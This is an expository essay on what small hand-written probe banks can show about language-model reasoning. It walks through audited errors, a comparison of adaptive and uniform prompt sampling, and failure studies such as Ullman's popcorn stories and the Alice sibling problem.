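# What Small Reasoning Probe Banks Can and Cannot Show About Language Models

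## From a wrong-looking answer to a claim about reasoning

A probe bank is a small, fixed set of questions that researchers write to expose particular kinds of error in a language model, an AI system that answers written prompts with text. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2026) describes banks of 12 to 18 hand-written tasks: arithmetic problems with a tempting shortcut, problems about order and other relations, and short puzzles that depend on an abstract rule. Li calls them "targeted probes, not broad reasoning benchmarks".

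*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a defined problem, a standard dataset, a metric that turns answers into a score, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by that score. Under the right sampling conditions, the score estimates how often a model would go wrong on new cases of the same kind. The author of a probe bank, by contrast, writes each question because they suspect a model will get it wrong, so the questions are not a random sample of any population. If a model gets 5 of 12 probes wrong, that fraction describes its performance on those probes and gives very little information about how often it errs in ordinary use.

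Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, traces this contrast to Oepen and Netter, who in 1995 distinguished test suites (controlled collections that isolate one feature of language at a time) from test corpora (samples of naturally occurring text). They wanted researchers to use both, and they complained that many test suites merely listed examples somebody had found interesting. Researchers later revived test suites for neural networks under the name "challenge sets". According to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), the hand-built ones typically had hundreds of examples, so a bank of a dozen is small even compared with other hand-built sets.

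People keep building small probe banks because a dozen questions cost almost nothing to run and one person can read every response. Li kept the number of permitted wordings low so that manual review stayed feasible. A small bank can also test directly for a suspected fault that an average score would hide. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed this idea from software engineering, where testers write cases for specific behaviours instead of waiting for bugs to turn up in a random sample. Most work on reasoning errors also starts with small tests. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, describe the usual order as "simple, intuitive tests" followed by larger evaluations to find out whether the failure is general. The problem arises when someone makes the general claim without running the larger evaluation.

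### One question, two wrong-looking answers

Here is an invented item, with invented answers:

> A shop sells pens only in packs of six. Lena has no pens and needs 20. She buys three packs. Does she now have enough pens?

The answer in the key is "no", since three packs hold 18 pens. The trap is that 20 divided by 6 is 3.33, which rounds to 3.

A program puts the question into a particular wording before sending it to the model. The full text that the model receives is the rendered prompt. Suppose the program adds an irrelevant sentence ("The shop also sells pencils in packs of 12") and an instruction to explain briefly. Li's scheme similarly has three slots for the answer format, a distracting sentence, and a cue about how to read the question. Each slot has three options, which makes 27 wordings per task and 324 for a bank of 12 tasks. Each combination of task and wording is a prompt key.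 If a model gives the same wrong answer to the same prompt key five times, those five answers count as one discovery.

The model then produces its raw response, often several sentences long, and a program called an answer extractor picks out the final answer. The extractor in *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) is fairly typical for mathematics. It searches for an explicit phrase such as "final answer is 3" or a boxed expression, and if it finds neither, it tries looser patterns such as "answer: 3". Loose patterns can pick up a number that the model mentioned in passing. The cruder extractor for Lena's pens takes the first sentence of the response, puts it in lower case and drops the full stop.

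Two responses to the same prompt might fare like this:

| Stage | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw response | "Yes. 20 divided by 6 is about 3, so three packs are enough." | "No, because three packs hold only 18 pens." |
| Extracted answer | yes | no, because three packs hold only 18 pens |
| Answer key | no | no |
| Automatic comparison | mismatch | mismatch |
| After a person reads it | audited error | false mismatch |

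The automatic record is the same for both. It shows a proxy mismatch: the extracted answer differs from the key, and nobody has yet checked why. Li puts the comparison in a compact form. For a task *t* with answer *a*, in wording *c*, there is a mismatch when

norm(E(M(R(*t*, *c*)))) ≠ norm(*a*)

This reads from the inside out. R renders the task in the chosen wording, M is the model's response, E extracts an answer, and norm tidies both sides before the comparison, for instance by cutting off an explanation after a "no". The crude scorer for Lena's pens lacks that last step, which is why response B fails. The two sides can differ because of an error by the model, which is responsible only for M, or because of an error in R, E, norm or *a*.

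An audited error is a mismatch for which a reviewer has confirmed that the question was valid as worded, that the extracted answer is the one the model gave, and that this answer is wrong. Response A meets all three conditions. Without the words "Lena has no pens", a model could fairly reply that it depends on what she has at home, and the question would be at fault. Response B is a false mismatch, which is a mismatch that is not the model's error. A wrong key, a faulty question or a formatting quirk can produce one.

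Reviewing only the mismatches can lower the error count but never raise it, because the reviewer doesn't see answers that match the key despite bad reasoning. For example, a model might answer "No. She needs 12 packs." The extractor keeps only "No," which matches the key even though the arithmetic is wrong. Li concedes that simple answer matching doesn't catch right answers reached for the wrong reason.

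### The ladder of claims

Hardly anyone publishes a probe bank in order to announce that two strings of text differed. Response A could end up as evidence for any of five claims, each of which goes further than the one before:

1. The answer did not match the key.
2. The model erred on this prompt.
3. The model errs on this task under other wordings too.
4. The model is weak at this family of tasks.
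5. The model ranks below another model, or it lacks (or has) reasoning ability in general.

The log of the run is enough to support the first claim, but the second needs the audit just described. Even then, the second claim covers only a single run, because a model's output can change when someone sends the same prompt again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, notes that some variation remains even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words, and recommends several trials per question. One error in ten runs and errors in all ten both support the second claim, despite the large difference in how often the model failed.

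For the third claim, the tester has to reword the question without changing its facts, arithmetic or correct answer. If the model says Lena has enough pens only when the pencils are in the prompt, the tester has found something about distraction, and the rounding trap may be irrelevant. Song and colleagues put performance that varies with such minor changes in a separate category, robustness issues. The useful evidence is the fraction of wordings that produce an error. Errors under 20 of the 27 wordings are evidence about the task, while an error under only one may have more to do with that wording. If a report prints only the wordings that failed, readers can't tell these cases apart.

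The fourth claim is the hardest to establish, partly because it requires deciding what the family is. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, takes up a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that any set of observations fits many incompatible generalisations. Response A fits both "the model rounds to the nearest whole number when it should round up" and "the model says yes whenever someone asks whether there is enough". Changing the number of pens Lena needs to 22 would separate these descriptions. Since 22 divided by 6 is 3.67, a model that rounds to the nearest whole number would calculate four packs and correctly say no, while a model that always says yes would be wrong again. A hundred more questions about 20 pens would not separate them. Reynolds makes the general point that further items written to the same narrow rule may not distinguish between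 rival descriptions of an ability.

The remaining difficulty is sampling. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify inferring expected performance on new cases from a test score: the test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. A probe bank fails the second condition by design, because its author deliberately looked for questions that would mislead a model. If the author also kept questions because the model under test had got them wrong, a practice known as adversarial selection, the first condition is doubtful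 too. A dozen items will rarely be enough to meet the third.

Researchers could still support the fourth claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that their conditions are sufficient and that weaker ones may be enough, depending on the inference. But researchers would have to define the family of tasks, produce new questions from it by a rule that doesn't depend on the model's past mistakes, and test enough of them to put a margin of error on the result.

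The fifth claim combines two claims that need different evidence. To rank two models, a tester needs comparable conditions for both and a gap too large to be explained by the choice of questions. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own items but not on the wider universe of items they came from. A claim about reasoning ability in general needs construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For claims of this type, Freiesleben and Zezulka add two requirements to the earlier ones. There must be a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and the test data must cover the behaviour the theory ties to that ability. Adding more questions does not by itself meet these requirements. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) makes a similar criticism of popular large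 benchmarks, which are also specific and finite despite their general names. The requirements also apply to favourable claims, so a perfect score on 12 probes does not establish that a model can reason.

Evidence for separate steps may also fail to join up. Reynolds writes this as a principle:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Two inferences can each be well supported without justifying the conclusion reached by chaining them. Suppose one group audits the pens error in a model that must answer in a single word, and another group shows that the same model, when allowed to work through a problem before answering, does badly on a large sample of packing problems. Both results may be sound, but they don't show that the pens error is an instance of the packing weakness, because the conditions changed between the two studies and nobody tested the connection.

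### Three views of a failure

Researchers disagree about how strong a claim a few failures can support. Some would count only audited errors and limit the claim to prompts like the ones that produced them. Others think failures on simple problems reveal a general weakness, or what Song and colleagues call "fundamental failures" that show up across many tasks. Still others think lists of failures understate what models can do, because a test may miss abilities that a model, in the words of the International Network's guide, "does not display under default settings".

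Some of this disagreement is about grading, and people can settle it by reading the transcripts to see how many of the listed failures are actually the model's errors. Some is about selection. Readers will judge a list of striking failures differently once they know how many questions the author tried and discarded, and whether the author chose which ones to keep based on a model's mistakes. People also disagree about sample size. Those who think one absurd answer exposes a missing ability see little need for a hundred more, but estimating an error rate requires them.

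The hardest question to settle is what a test can identify. Suppose the model says that Lena has enough pens, then gets the question right when the prompt tells it to check its multiplication. This is an elicitation failure, a wrong answer from a model that gives the right one when asked differently. Someone who holds the second view will say that a model that needs the reminder doesn't reason reliably. Someone who holds the third will say that the model had the ability but the first prompt didn't elicit it. The two transcripts are consistent with both views.

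## The view that only audited errors count

Li, a researcher at the Institute of Science Tokyo, takes the strictest of the three views. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning*, released in May 2026, uses a mismatch with the answer key only to select a response for review. If nobody reads the response, or if the reviewers can't settle what went wrong, Li doesn't count the mismatch as an error. Li uses the confirmed errors to support claims only about the prompts and models tested.

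Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had already applied part of this rule in *Adversarial NLI*. They paid people to write statements that a model would misclassify. The model had to decide whether each statement followed from a passage, contradicted it, or did neither. It disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of the examples, but other people who checked these disagreements confirmed a model error in only 9.52% of all examples, or about half of the apparent errors. Li adds a fixed list of prompts, a fixed number of queries, and a comparison with a simpler way of choosing prompts.

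### Tasks, wordings and labels

Li writes each task as a tuple, which is just an ordered list of its parts:

t = (id, f, q, a, v)

Here id is a permanent label, f is the family the task belongs to, and q is the question in its standard wording. a is the answer, with a rule for deciding which other answers are equivalent, and v is a set of tags for the automatic checks. For the question about Lena's pens, f would be arithmetic and a would be "no", with a rule that "No, she needs another pack" also counts.

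Each wording c has a format slot, a distractor slot, and a reading cue. The format slot holds an instruction to answer directly, explain briefly, or check for a tempting shortcut. The distractor slot is empty or holds either an irrelevant number or a sentence suggesting a plausible shortcut. The reading cue is an instruction to read the question normally, in reverse, or by interleaving its parts, although the question itself stays in its usual order. Some of these options make the task harder, but the instruction to check for a shortcut is closer to a hint.

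With 27 wordings per task, a bank of 12 tasks has 324 possible prompts and a bank of 18 has 486. Li doesn't give these totals, which come from multiplying the options. They are upper limits because a program rejects any prompt that is too long or has lost essential parts of the task.

That program checks a prompt's length, whether certain key words from the task are still there, and whether an answer key exists. It can't check whether the prompt still means the same thing. Li therefore separates structural validity, which software can check, from semantic validity, which a reader has to judge. A prompt is semantically valid if it keeps the facts, operations and relations of the original task and has the same correct answer.

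The mismatch indicator F(x) is 1 if the automatic comparison described earlier gives a mismatch and 0 if it gives a match. Here x stands for the task, its wording and the finished prompt together.

A separate label, A(x), marks audited errors. It is 1 only if reviewers have accepted the prompt, the extraction and the verdict that the answer is wrong. If the model is wrong but the prompt has changed the task, A(x) is 0.

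The main result of a run is its audited yield, the number of audited errors divided by the number of queries Q:

Y = (1/Q) Σ A(x)

The sum covers every query, including those nobody reviewed. If a tester makes 45 queries, finds four mismatches and confirms three of them, the yield is 3/45, or 6.7%. Leaving the doubtful cases in the denominator makes it hard to exaggerate how many errors a test has found, but it also makes a low yield poor evidence that a model is reliable. An early version of Li's bank, v1, produced 29 mismatches in 270 responses, and a preliminary reviewer judged 26 of them to be model errors. Because nobody completed the second review, Li makes no claim about them. The formula would give v1 a yield of zero, and a reader who saw only that figure might think the models had made no errors.

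Li also defines the query-to-first-audited-failure, T₁ = min{q : A(x_q) = 1}. If the first six queries produce no audited error and the seventh does, T₁ is 7. The paper reports that the adaptive method showed no advantage on T₁, among other measures, but gives no T₁ values.

### Choosing which prompts to send

A tester with 45 queries has to choose among 324 possible prompts. The simple method is uniform sampling, which picks a task at random and then gives each option in each slot a one-in-three chance. Li compares this with Component-Adaptive Prompt Sampling (CAPS), which picks tasks the same way but gradually favours the options that have appeared in mismatched prompts.

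CAPS keeps a score s for each of the nine options. In each round it turns the scores for a slot into probabilities. The probability of option j is

π(j) = max(0.001, 1 + s_j/τ) / Σ_k max(0.001, 1 + s_k/τ)

where the sum runs over the three options in that slot. The floor of 0.001 keeps every option possible. The quantity τ, known as the temperature, falls as the run goes on according to τ = max(0.2, 1 − i/I), where i is the current round and I is the number of rounds. A lower temperature makes the same difference in scores matter more.

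After the model answers, CAPS updates the scores of the three options it has just used:

s ← s + 0.05 (r − s)

Here r is F(x), so it is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. The other six scores stay where they were.

Suppose all the scores start at zero and the first mismatch comes from a prompt with an irrelevant number in it. The score for that distractor rises to 0.05. If τ is still close to 1, its probability goes from 33.3% to about 34.4%. By the end of the run, when τ has fallen to 0.2, the same score would give it a probability of 38.5%. CAPS adjusts slowly, then, and Li's runs were short: 15 queries for each random seed in the earlier comparisons and 24 in the last one. (A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, so different seeds give separate repetitions.)

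The design has other weaknesses. A mismatch raises the scores of all three options in the prompt, even if only one caused it. If a task is hard for the model in every wording, the options that happened to appear with it get higher scores, because CAPS never changes how often it picks each task. Since r comes from F rather than A, a formatting fault that causes false mismatches also raises the scores, just as a real error does.

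None of this would be visible in the results without a baseline. A report on CAPS alone could list 30 confirmed errors as the product of a clever search. Uniform sampling shows how many errors a tester would have found without the search. To make it a fair, matched baseline, Li gives both methods the same tasks, models, number of queries, answer extractor and review.

### The results

Li first checked the software by running both methods on a scripted stand-in for a model, and they tied, as they should have. The real tests used three small models that anyone can download: Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 Mini and Mistral-7B. In the table, v2 is a revised bank of 12 tasks and v3 is a bank of 18. The v4 runs also use the v3 bank, but every CAPS score starts at zero. Earlier configurations used "stressor priors", which are starting scores fixed in advance. A row is one response. The totals are sums of the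 figures Li reports.

| | v2 | v3 | v4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | All three | Qwen | Qwen | |
| Responses | 270 | 90 | 192 | 552 |
| Mismatches | 33 | 6 | 26 | 65 |
| Confirmed rows | 32 | 5 | 24 | 61 |
| Confirmed rows, CAPS | 15 | 2 | 13 | 30 |
| Confirmed rows, uniform | 17 | 3 | 11 | 31 |
| Prompt keys with a confirmed error | 13 | 3 | 12 | 28 |
| Keys found by both methods | 9 | 2 | 11 | 22 |
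| Keys found by CAPS only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Keys found by uniform only | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

CAPS and uniform sampling each had half of the responses in v2, v3 and v4. The audited yields were 11.1% for CAPS and 12.6% for uniform sampling in v2, 4.4% and 6.7% in v3, and 13.5% and 11.5% in v4. Overall, CAPS produced 30 confirmed errors and uniform sampling produced 31, from 276 queries each. Li concludes that the study found no evidence that CAPS has an advantage, and says that future adaptive methods should have to beat the same kind of baseline on audited errors.

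Reviewers rejected only four of the 65 mismatches: one for an extraction fault in v2, one for an answer-format fault in v3, and two in v4, both responses to the same prompt, for the formatting of a yes/no answer. They rejected none because the wording had changed the task. The short answers and the limited set of wordings probably explain much of this. Review can also reject very few errors on fact questions. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), two annotators confirmed 493 of 500 automatically flagged errors. But review can reject most apparent errors when the answers are long formulas and the answer keys are themselves doubtful. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* by Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), experts blamed the model for only 19 of 308 apparent errors.

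Counting prompt keys made a much bigger difference, reducing the total from 61 to 28. Reporting the 65 mismatches as 65 discovered failures would have overstated the total by 37, with only four of those due to grading faults and the other 33 due to repeated counting.

### What the repeats were

Most of the repeats come from the same prompt appearing under both methods or with more than one model, rather than from one method sending it to the same model twice. The 61 rows contain 58 distinct keys when each combination of method and model is counted separately, but only 28 when the lists are combined.

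In v3 and v4 there was only one model, so merging the lists removes repeats of the same model's error on the same prompt. In v2, merging also combines errors by different models. If Qwen and Mistral both fail on a prompt, that counts as one prompt key even though two models failed. The published counts imply between 17 and 24 distinct model-prompt pairs in v2, compared with 32 rows and 13 keys. (The lower limit assumes that uniform sampling found every CAPS prompt on the same model, except for the one key that only CAPS found. The upper limit assumes as little overlap as the total of 13 keys allows.) Prompt keys are the right unit for counting the troublesome prompts a bank has produced, but model-prompt pairs are better for counting each model's failures.

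The figure of 28 may be slightly too high, since v3 and v4 used the same bank and model and some of their keys could coincide. The 28 keys also don't necessarily represent 28 weaknesses, because twelve keys could come from 12 tasks or from one task in 12 wordings. The confirmed cases in v3 weren't all variations on one question, since they included a hypothetical about a gate, a ticket-counting problem and a puzzle about which container holds a key. A reader would also need to know which wordings of the same task the model got right to judge how consistently the model makes an error.

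The overlap in v4 is surprisingly large. Li suggests that both methods reached the "same small brittle region" of the possible prompts, but each method made only 96 draws from a list of 486. Li gave both methods the same sequence of tasks, and a typical task in the overlap calculation came up about six times for each method. If the methods then chose wordings independently, each draw of a task had a 1 in 27 chance of producing a particular wording, so a prompt that CAPS had sent had roughly a one-in-five chance of also appearing under uniform sampling. We would expect uniform sampling to repeat two or three of the 12 prompts with confirmed errors under CAPS, but it repeated 11. Even if all the errors had come from tasks that appeared twice as often as usual, we would expect it to repeat only four or five.

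A more likely explanation is that both methods sent mostly the same prompts. If they started from the same random seed, and CAPS began with equal probabilities and hardly changed them, the same random numbers would usually have picked the same options. This is an inference from the counts. Li says the wording choices were not paired, but that may only mean that nothing forced them to agree. If the inference is right, v4 came close to comparing uniform sampling with itself, and about half of its 24 confirmed rows are repeats that using seeds differently would have avoided.

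The null result is good evidence that CAPS wasn't worth using at these settings and with so few queries, but it is weak evidence about adaptive sampling in general, which might do better with larger updates or longer runs. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and Li makes no claim about statistical significance. Even if we treat all 552 responses as independent, which is generous, a rough 95% interval for the difference in yield extends about five percentage points in each direction. Yields were only around 11%, so either method could still have a useful advantage.

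Uniform sampling can also support an estimate for the whole list of prompts, because it draws at random from a known list, though the paper doesn't make one. In v4 it produced 11 confirmed errors in 96 queries. A standard 95% interval for that proportion is about 6.5% to 19%, so Qwen would give confirmed wrong answers to roughly 30 to 95 of the 486 prompts if it were run on all of them. This estimate applies only to the 18 tasks, which one person chose, and doesn't extend to others. CAPS can't support the same simple calculation because it changes its sampling probabilities as it goes. Running all 486 prompts once would be better still, and would take fewer queries than the 552 that Li made.

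### Errors that nobody looked for

Reviewers read the 65 mismatches. They had no reason to open the other 487 responses, so any errors in those stayed hidden.

Some of the responses that reviewers don't see could be errors in Li's own sense, with a wrong final answer. The extractor looks for a line giving the final answer, and if there isn't one, it searches the response for something that fits the expected form. Li describes this search as conservative, but a model could respond to the pens question, where the correct answer is "no", with "You might think no, but three packs are enough." If the extractor picked out "no", it would record a match, reviewers would never see the response, and the yield would be too low.

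Other responses may reach the right answer by bad reasoning, like the earlier "No" based on Lena needing 12 packs. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, studied this in three small models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In one example, a model working out 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2, which should give 16, but then writes 12, the correct answer. Three larger language models scored each step of a solution as right (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and Advani counted a solution as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By that standard, 50% of Mistral's correct answers and 69% of Qwen's rested on flawed reasoning.

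Those percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. A four-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step solution with one wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and passes. The judges were also language models, and although their agreement with one another was good (0.657, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), they still disputed many steps. The tasks also differed from Li's, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the 487 unread responses. Even a much lower rate would matter, though. If one in ten of those responses had bad reasoning behind a correct answer, that would be about 49 cases, not far short of the 61 confirmed errors.

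Stronger models also do this, at least on questions chosen to provoke it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a set of 32 mathematics questions that a weaker baseline model had answered correctly only by invalid derivations. The false-positive counts on these questions were 4 out of 29 for GPT-5-thinking and 12 out of 25 for o4-mini. Because of this selection, the counts show that the problem can occur in these models but not how common it is.

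A supporter of the audit-only view can fairly reply that A(x) is a label for wrong answers and was never meant to measure reasoning. But this means that an audited yield isn't a rate of reasoning errors, even when every question in the bank is a reasoning question. Reading the matches would only partly fix this, because a third of the wordings include an instruction to answer directly, and a reviewer can't assess the reasoning behind a bare "no".

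### Whether anyone else can check the audit

An audit can also go wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Yanhang Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) re-examined their own tests of safety benchmarks and recorded the faults they found. When they tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about common misconceptions, their extractor read only 44% of the answers and marked the rest wrong. A review of mismatches would soon have exposed that. Another fault would have been harder to catch this way. On a test made of paired sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, their program treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice. Mistral-7B scored 99%, which looked like excellent fairness but meant nearly the opposite. Almost all of the affected answers were matches, so a reviewer checking only mismatches would have seen just the remaining 1%.

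Li and colleagues also introduced a new fault while repairing an old one, and noticed it only because they looked at the detailed output for each test. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see the evidence behind an audit. The study's default public package is disappointing for a method built on review, because it contains the prompts, the reviewers' labels and a hash of each response, but not the responses themselves. A hash is a short code computed from a text that can show whether a stored copy has changed, but nobody can read the text from it. Outsiders can recalculate the 61 from the labels, but can't check whether the labels are right.

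As a legal precaution, Li is withholding the responses until someone has reviewed the terms for redistributing them. In the meantime, other researchers can rerun the prompts, since the models can be downloaded. This works best for v3 and v4, where Li recorded the exact revision of Qwen. For v2, which supplied more than half of the confirmed rows, the records include only the models' names.

In v2 and v3, the second reviewer couldn't see the preliminary verdict but could see which model and sampling method had produced each response, which might influence a close decision. (The annotators for *The Alignment Paradox* didn't know which model they were judging.) With only two rejections in v2 and v3 together, there is little sign that knowing the source affected the comparison. In v4, reviewers judged each prompt key once and applied the verdict to every matching response. This saves work, but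 if a model answered the same prompt in two different ways, one verdict might not fit both.

### How far the results reach

The three models are small and date from 2024, which makes them old by the standards of late 2026. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B as their example of a mid-sized model. An error by Qwen2.5-7B on a ticket-counting problem is still an error by that model, but it is very weak evidence of what newer models would do with the same prompt. Running the prompts, which are already public, on newer models would cost little.

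An audit also doesn't explain why an answer was wrong. For example, the distractor that suggests a plausible shortcut might read, in the version for Lena's pens, "Twenty divided by six is about three, so three packs should do." If a model answers "yes", a reviewer who accepts the prompt as valid will confirm the error. The error gets the same label whether the model rounded when it shouldn't have or went along with a claim in the prompt that it would have rejected if asked about it directly. Comparing answers with and without the suggestion would help distinguish these causes. The set of wordings allows that comparison, but a random sample may not include both versions of a task.

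Li says that the materials are "not for ranking models or certifying broad reasoning ability". This rules out drawing conclusions from Mistral's share of the confirmed rows in v2 (21 of 32), and it leaves open whether any of the errors belong to a wider pattern. A researcher could accept all 61 confirmed rows and still think Li is too cautious, arguing that a model that fails a simple ticket-counting problem has a weakness that will show up elsewhere.

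## The view that failures on simple problems reveal a general weakness

When people say that a model can reason, they usually mean that it has learned a method that works for a whole class of problems, just as a child who can add can add numbers they haven't seen before. The argument for this view is that such a claim is universal, so one good counterexample refutes it, however many other questions the model gets right.

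In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the Harvard psychologist Ullman illustrates this view with a multiplication example. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorised answers, because a real multiplication algorithm "should be robust to simple alterations of the inputs". Ullman concludes that outlying failures should count for more than average success, and that researchers should start with a strong presumption that a model lacks the ability being tested.

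Since a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, the claim has to be about probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability that the model answers question x correctly, and let D be a class of simple problems. The claim that the model reasons robustly about D is then

p(x) ≥ 1 − ε for every x in D

where ε is a small allowance for slips. To refute this, a tester needs only one question in D for which p(x) is clearly lower than 1 − ε.

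The logic is valid, so most of the disagreement is about whether a particular question belongs in D. Ullman's example is a little unfair because 213 × 261 is harder than 5 × 5, and plenty of people who know how to multiply would get the harder problem wrong in their heads. A better counterexample changes the question without making it harder.

### A transparent bag of popcorn

Ullman's own experiment comes closer to this. Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label and can't see inside it. GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of being the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". Ullman then made the bag transparent, and the model still gave "chocolate" 95%. It gave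 98% when the story said Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

One of Ullman's results depended on a typing error. A second prompt asked which food Sam was delighted to have found. Ullman first reported that the model got this wrong for the transparent bag too, then discovered an accidental double space in the prompt. With a single space, the model favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. Supporters of this view can reasonably call this sensitivity to spacing more evidence of fragility, but it also shows that one prompt can easily give the wrong impression of how a model handles a story.

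It is also unclear which ability the model lacked. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story in small steps, each designed to test one explanation of the failure. They found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that later work showed that spelling out such implied facts removes many of the errors on Ullman's stories. A model that needs this help doesn't understand the stories reliably, but it may be failing to infer what people can see through a transparent container rather than failing to reason about beliefs.

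### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

The best-known study of this kind is *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024). In its test problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters Alice's brother has. If they all have the same parents, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The usual wrong answer is M.

The researchers made four variations by changing the numbers. Alice has three brothers and six sisters (the answer is 7), four brothers and two sisters (3), one brother and four sisters (5), or four brothers and one sister (2). They also used three types of prompt. The Standard prompt asks for the answer in a fixed format, the Thinking prompt also tells the model to think carefully and check for mistakes, and the Restricted prompt forbids any text except the answer.

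They ran GPT-4 60 times on each variation. Under all three types of prompt, its success rate was close to 0 when Alice had four sisters and close to 1 when she had one. Averaged over variations and prompt types, GPT-4o got 65% right and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most models stayed well below 20% and some never gave a correct answer.

If a model fails 60 times out of 60, its true success rate on that prompt is very likely below 6%, so bad luck can't explain a rate near zero. Taking the most common answer from many runs doesn't help, because on the hard variations that answer was wrong. Unlike Li's reviewers, the researchers also read correct responses from the weaker models and marked them as failures if the model had reached the right number by accident.

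### What the control questions rule out

A model might get the problem about Alice's family wrong for mundane reasons, such as misreading the numbers, adding badly, or not realising that "she" makes Alice a girl. Nezhurina and colleagues tested for these with three control problems, which they call AIW Light. These keep the description of the family but change the final question.

| Control question | Answer | What success is meant to rule out |
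|---|---|---|
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Trouble with adding, or with the idea of siblings |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Trouble with basic family relations |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Failure to count Alice as a girl along with her sisters |

Most models got close to 100% on all three, including Command R+, which never solved the original problem. The most informative comparison is the family with four sisters and one brother. Its description is word for word the same in the original problem and in the question about girls, and the answer to both is 5. Only the final question differs. (Adding the two stated numbers also happens to give 5 here, but that shortcut fails in the other three variations of the girls question, and most models did well on those too.)

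A control problem is only useful if a model can't pass it by a shortcut. The question about Alice's sister fails this test because the description already states the number of brothers, so a model can answer correctly by repeating the number attached to the word in the question. On the original problem, the same shortcut produces M, the usual wrong answer. Success on this control is therefore weak evidence that the model understands the family relationships. The question about girls is a much better control because repetition gives the wrong answer.

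The controls are strong evidence that the models could read the description and do the arithmetic. The remaining difficulty is looking at the family from the brother's position, where Alice is one of the sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models have a "generic" deficit in generalization and basic reasoning, but ruling out the simpler causes doesn't establish this. A narrow fault, such as forgetting to count the person the problem is about, would produce the same results.

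To show that the problem is more general, the researchers wrote several other templates. One gives Alice a brother called Bob and asks how many brothers she has. Another replaces siblings with friends, a third asks about cousins, and a fourth describes two circles of colleagues that share one member. Many models again did badly or did much better on some variations than on others. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from nearly 100% to 20% on the friends problem when only the numbers changed.

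This extends the finding well beyond one sentence about siblings. But all of these templates require the model to count the members of a group while tracking whom to include or leave out. They support a claim about that family of problems, and a single narrow fault would cause failures on all of them.

### Whether the variations are equally hard

Changing the numbers seems to change how hard the problems are for the models, although Nezhurina and colleagues say it leaves the difficulty exactly the same. In their results, GPT-4 did well with one sister and badly with four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved every variation of the original except the one with six sisters. DeepSeek R1 scored high on the friends problem with one female friend and low with six, and o3-mini went from over 90% with one female colleague to under 10% with six. Llama 2 70B is an exception, since it did well only with four sisters.

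Perhaps the models do better when there are few enough people to track one by one. This is a guess, but if it's right, much of the variation is a predictable effect of group size rather than random fragility. A model that can handle two sisters but not seven still lacks a general method, so its failure is still a counterexample. But the explanation for the failure would be different, and so would the prediction about which other problems the model will fail.

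Testing people on the same variations is a good way to check whether a change is harmless. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes such a test, using analogy puzzles with ordinary, shuffled and symbol alphabets. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the GPT models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones. On somewhat harder puzzles, people's accuracy also fell substantially when symbols replaced letters, so a drop in a model's score on those puzzles is weaker evidence of a fault specific to models.

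### From "complete breakdown" to "deficits"

The 2024 preprint of *Alice in Wonderland* had the subtitle "Simple Tasks Showing Complete Reasoning Breakdown in State-Of-the-Art Large Language Models", and its abstract reported the breakdown in all leading models claimed to have strong abilities. A workshop version from the same year changed the subtitle to "Severe Generalization and Basic Reasoning Deficits". The journal version, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (2026), has neither "breakdown" nor "severe" in its title, and its abstract reports a deficit in "most" leading models. The abstract also reports that reasoning models did clearly better than conventional ones, although their scores still fluctuated strongly.

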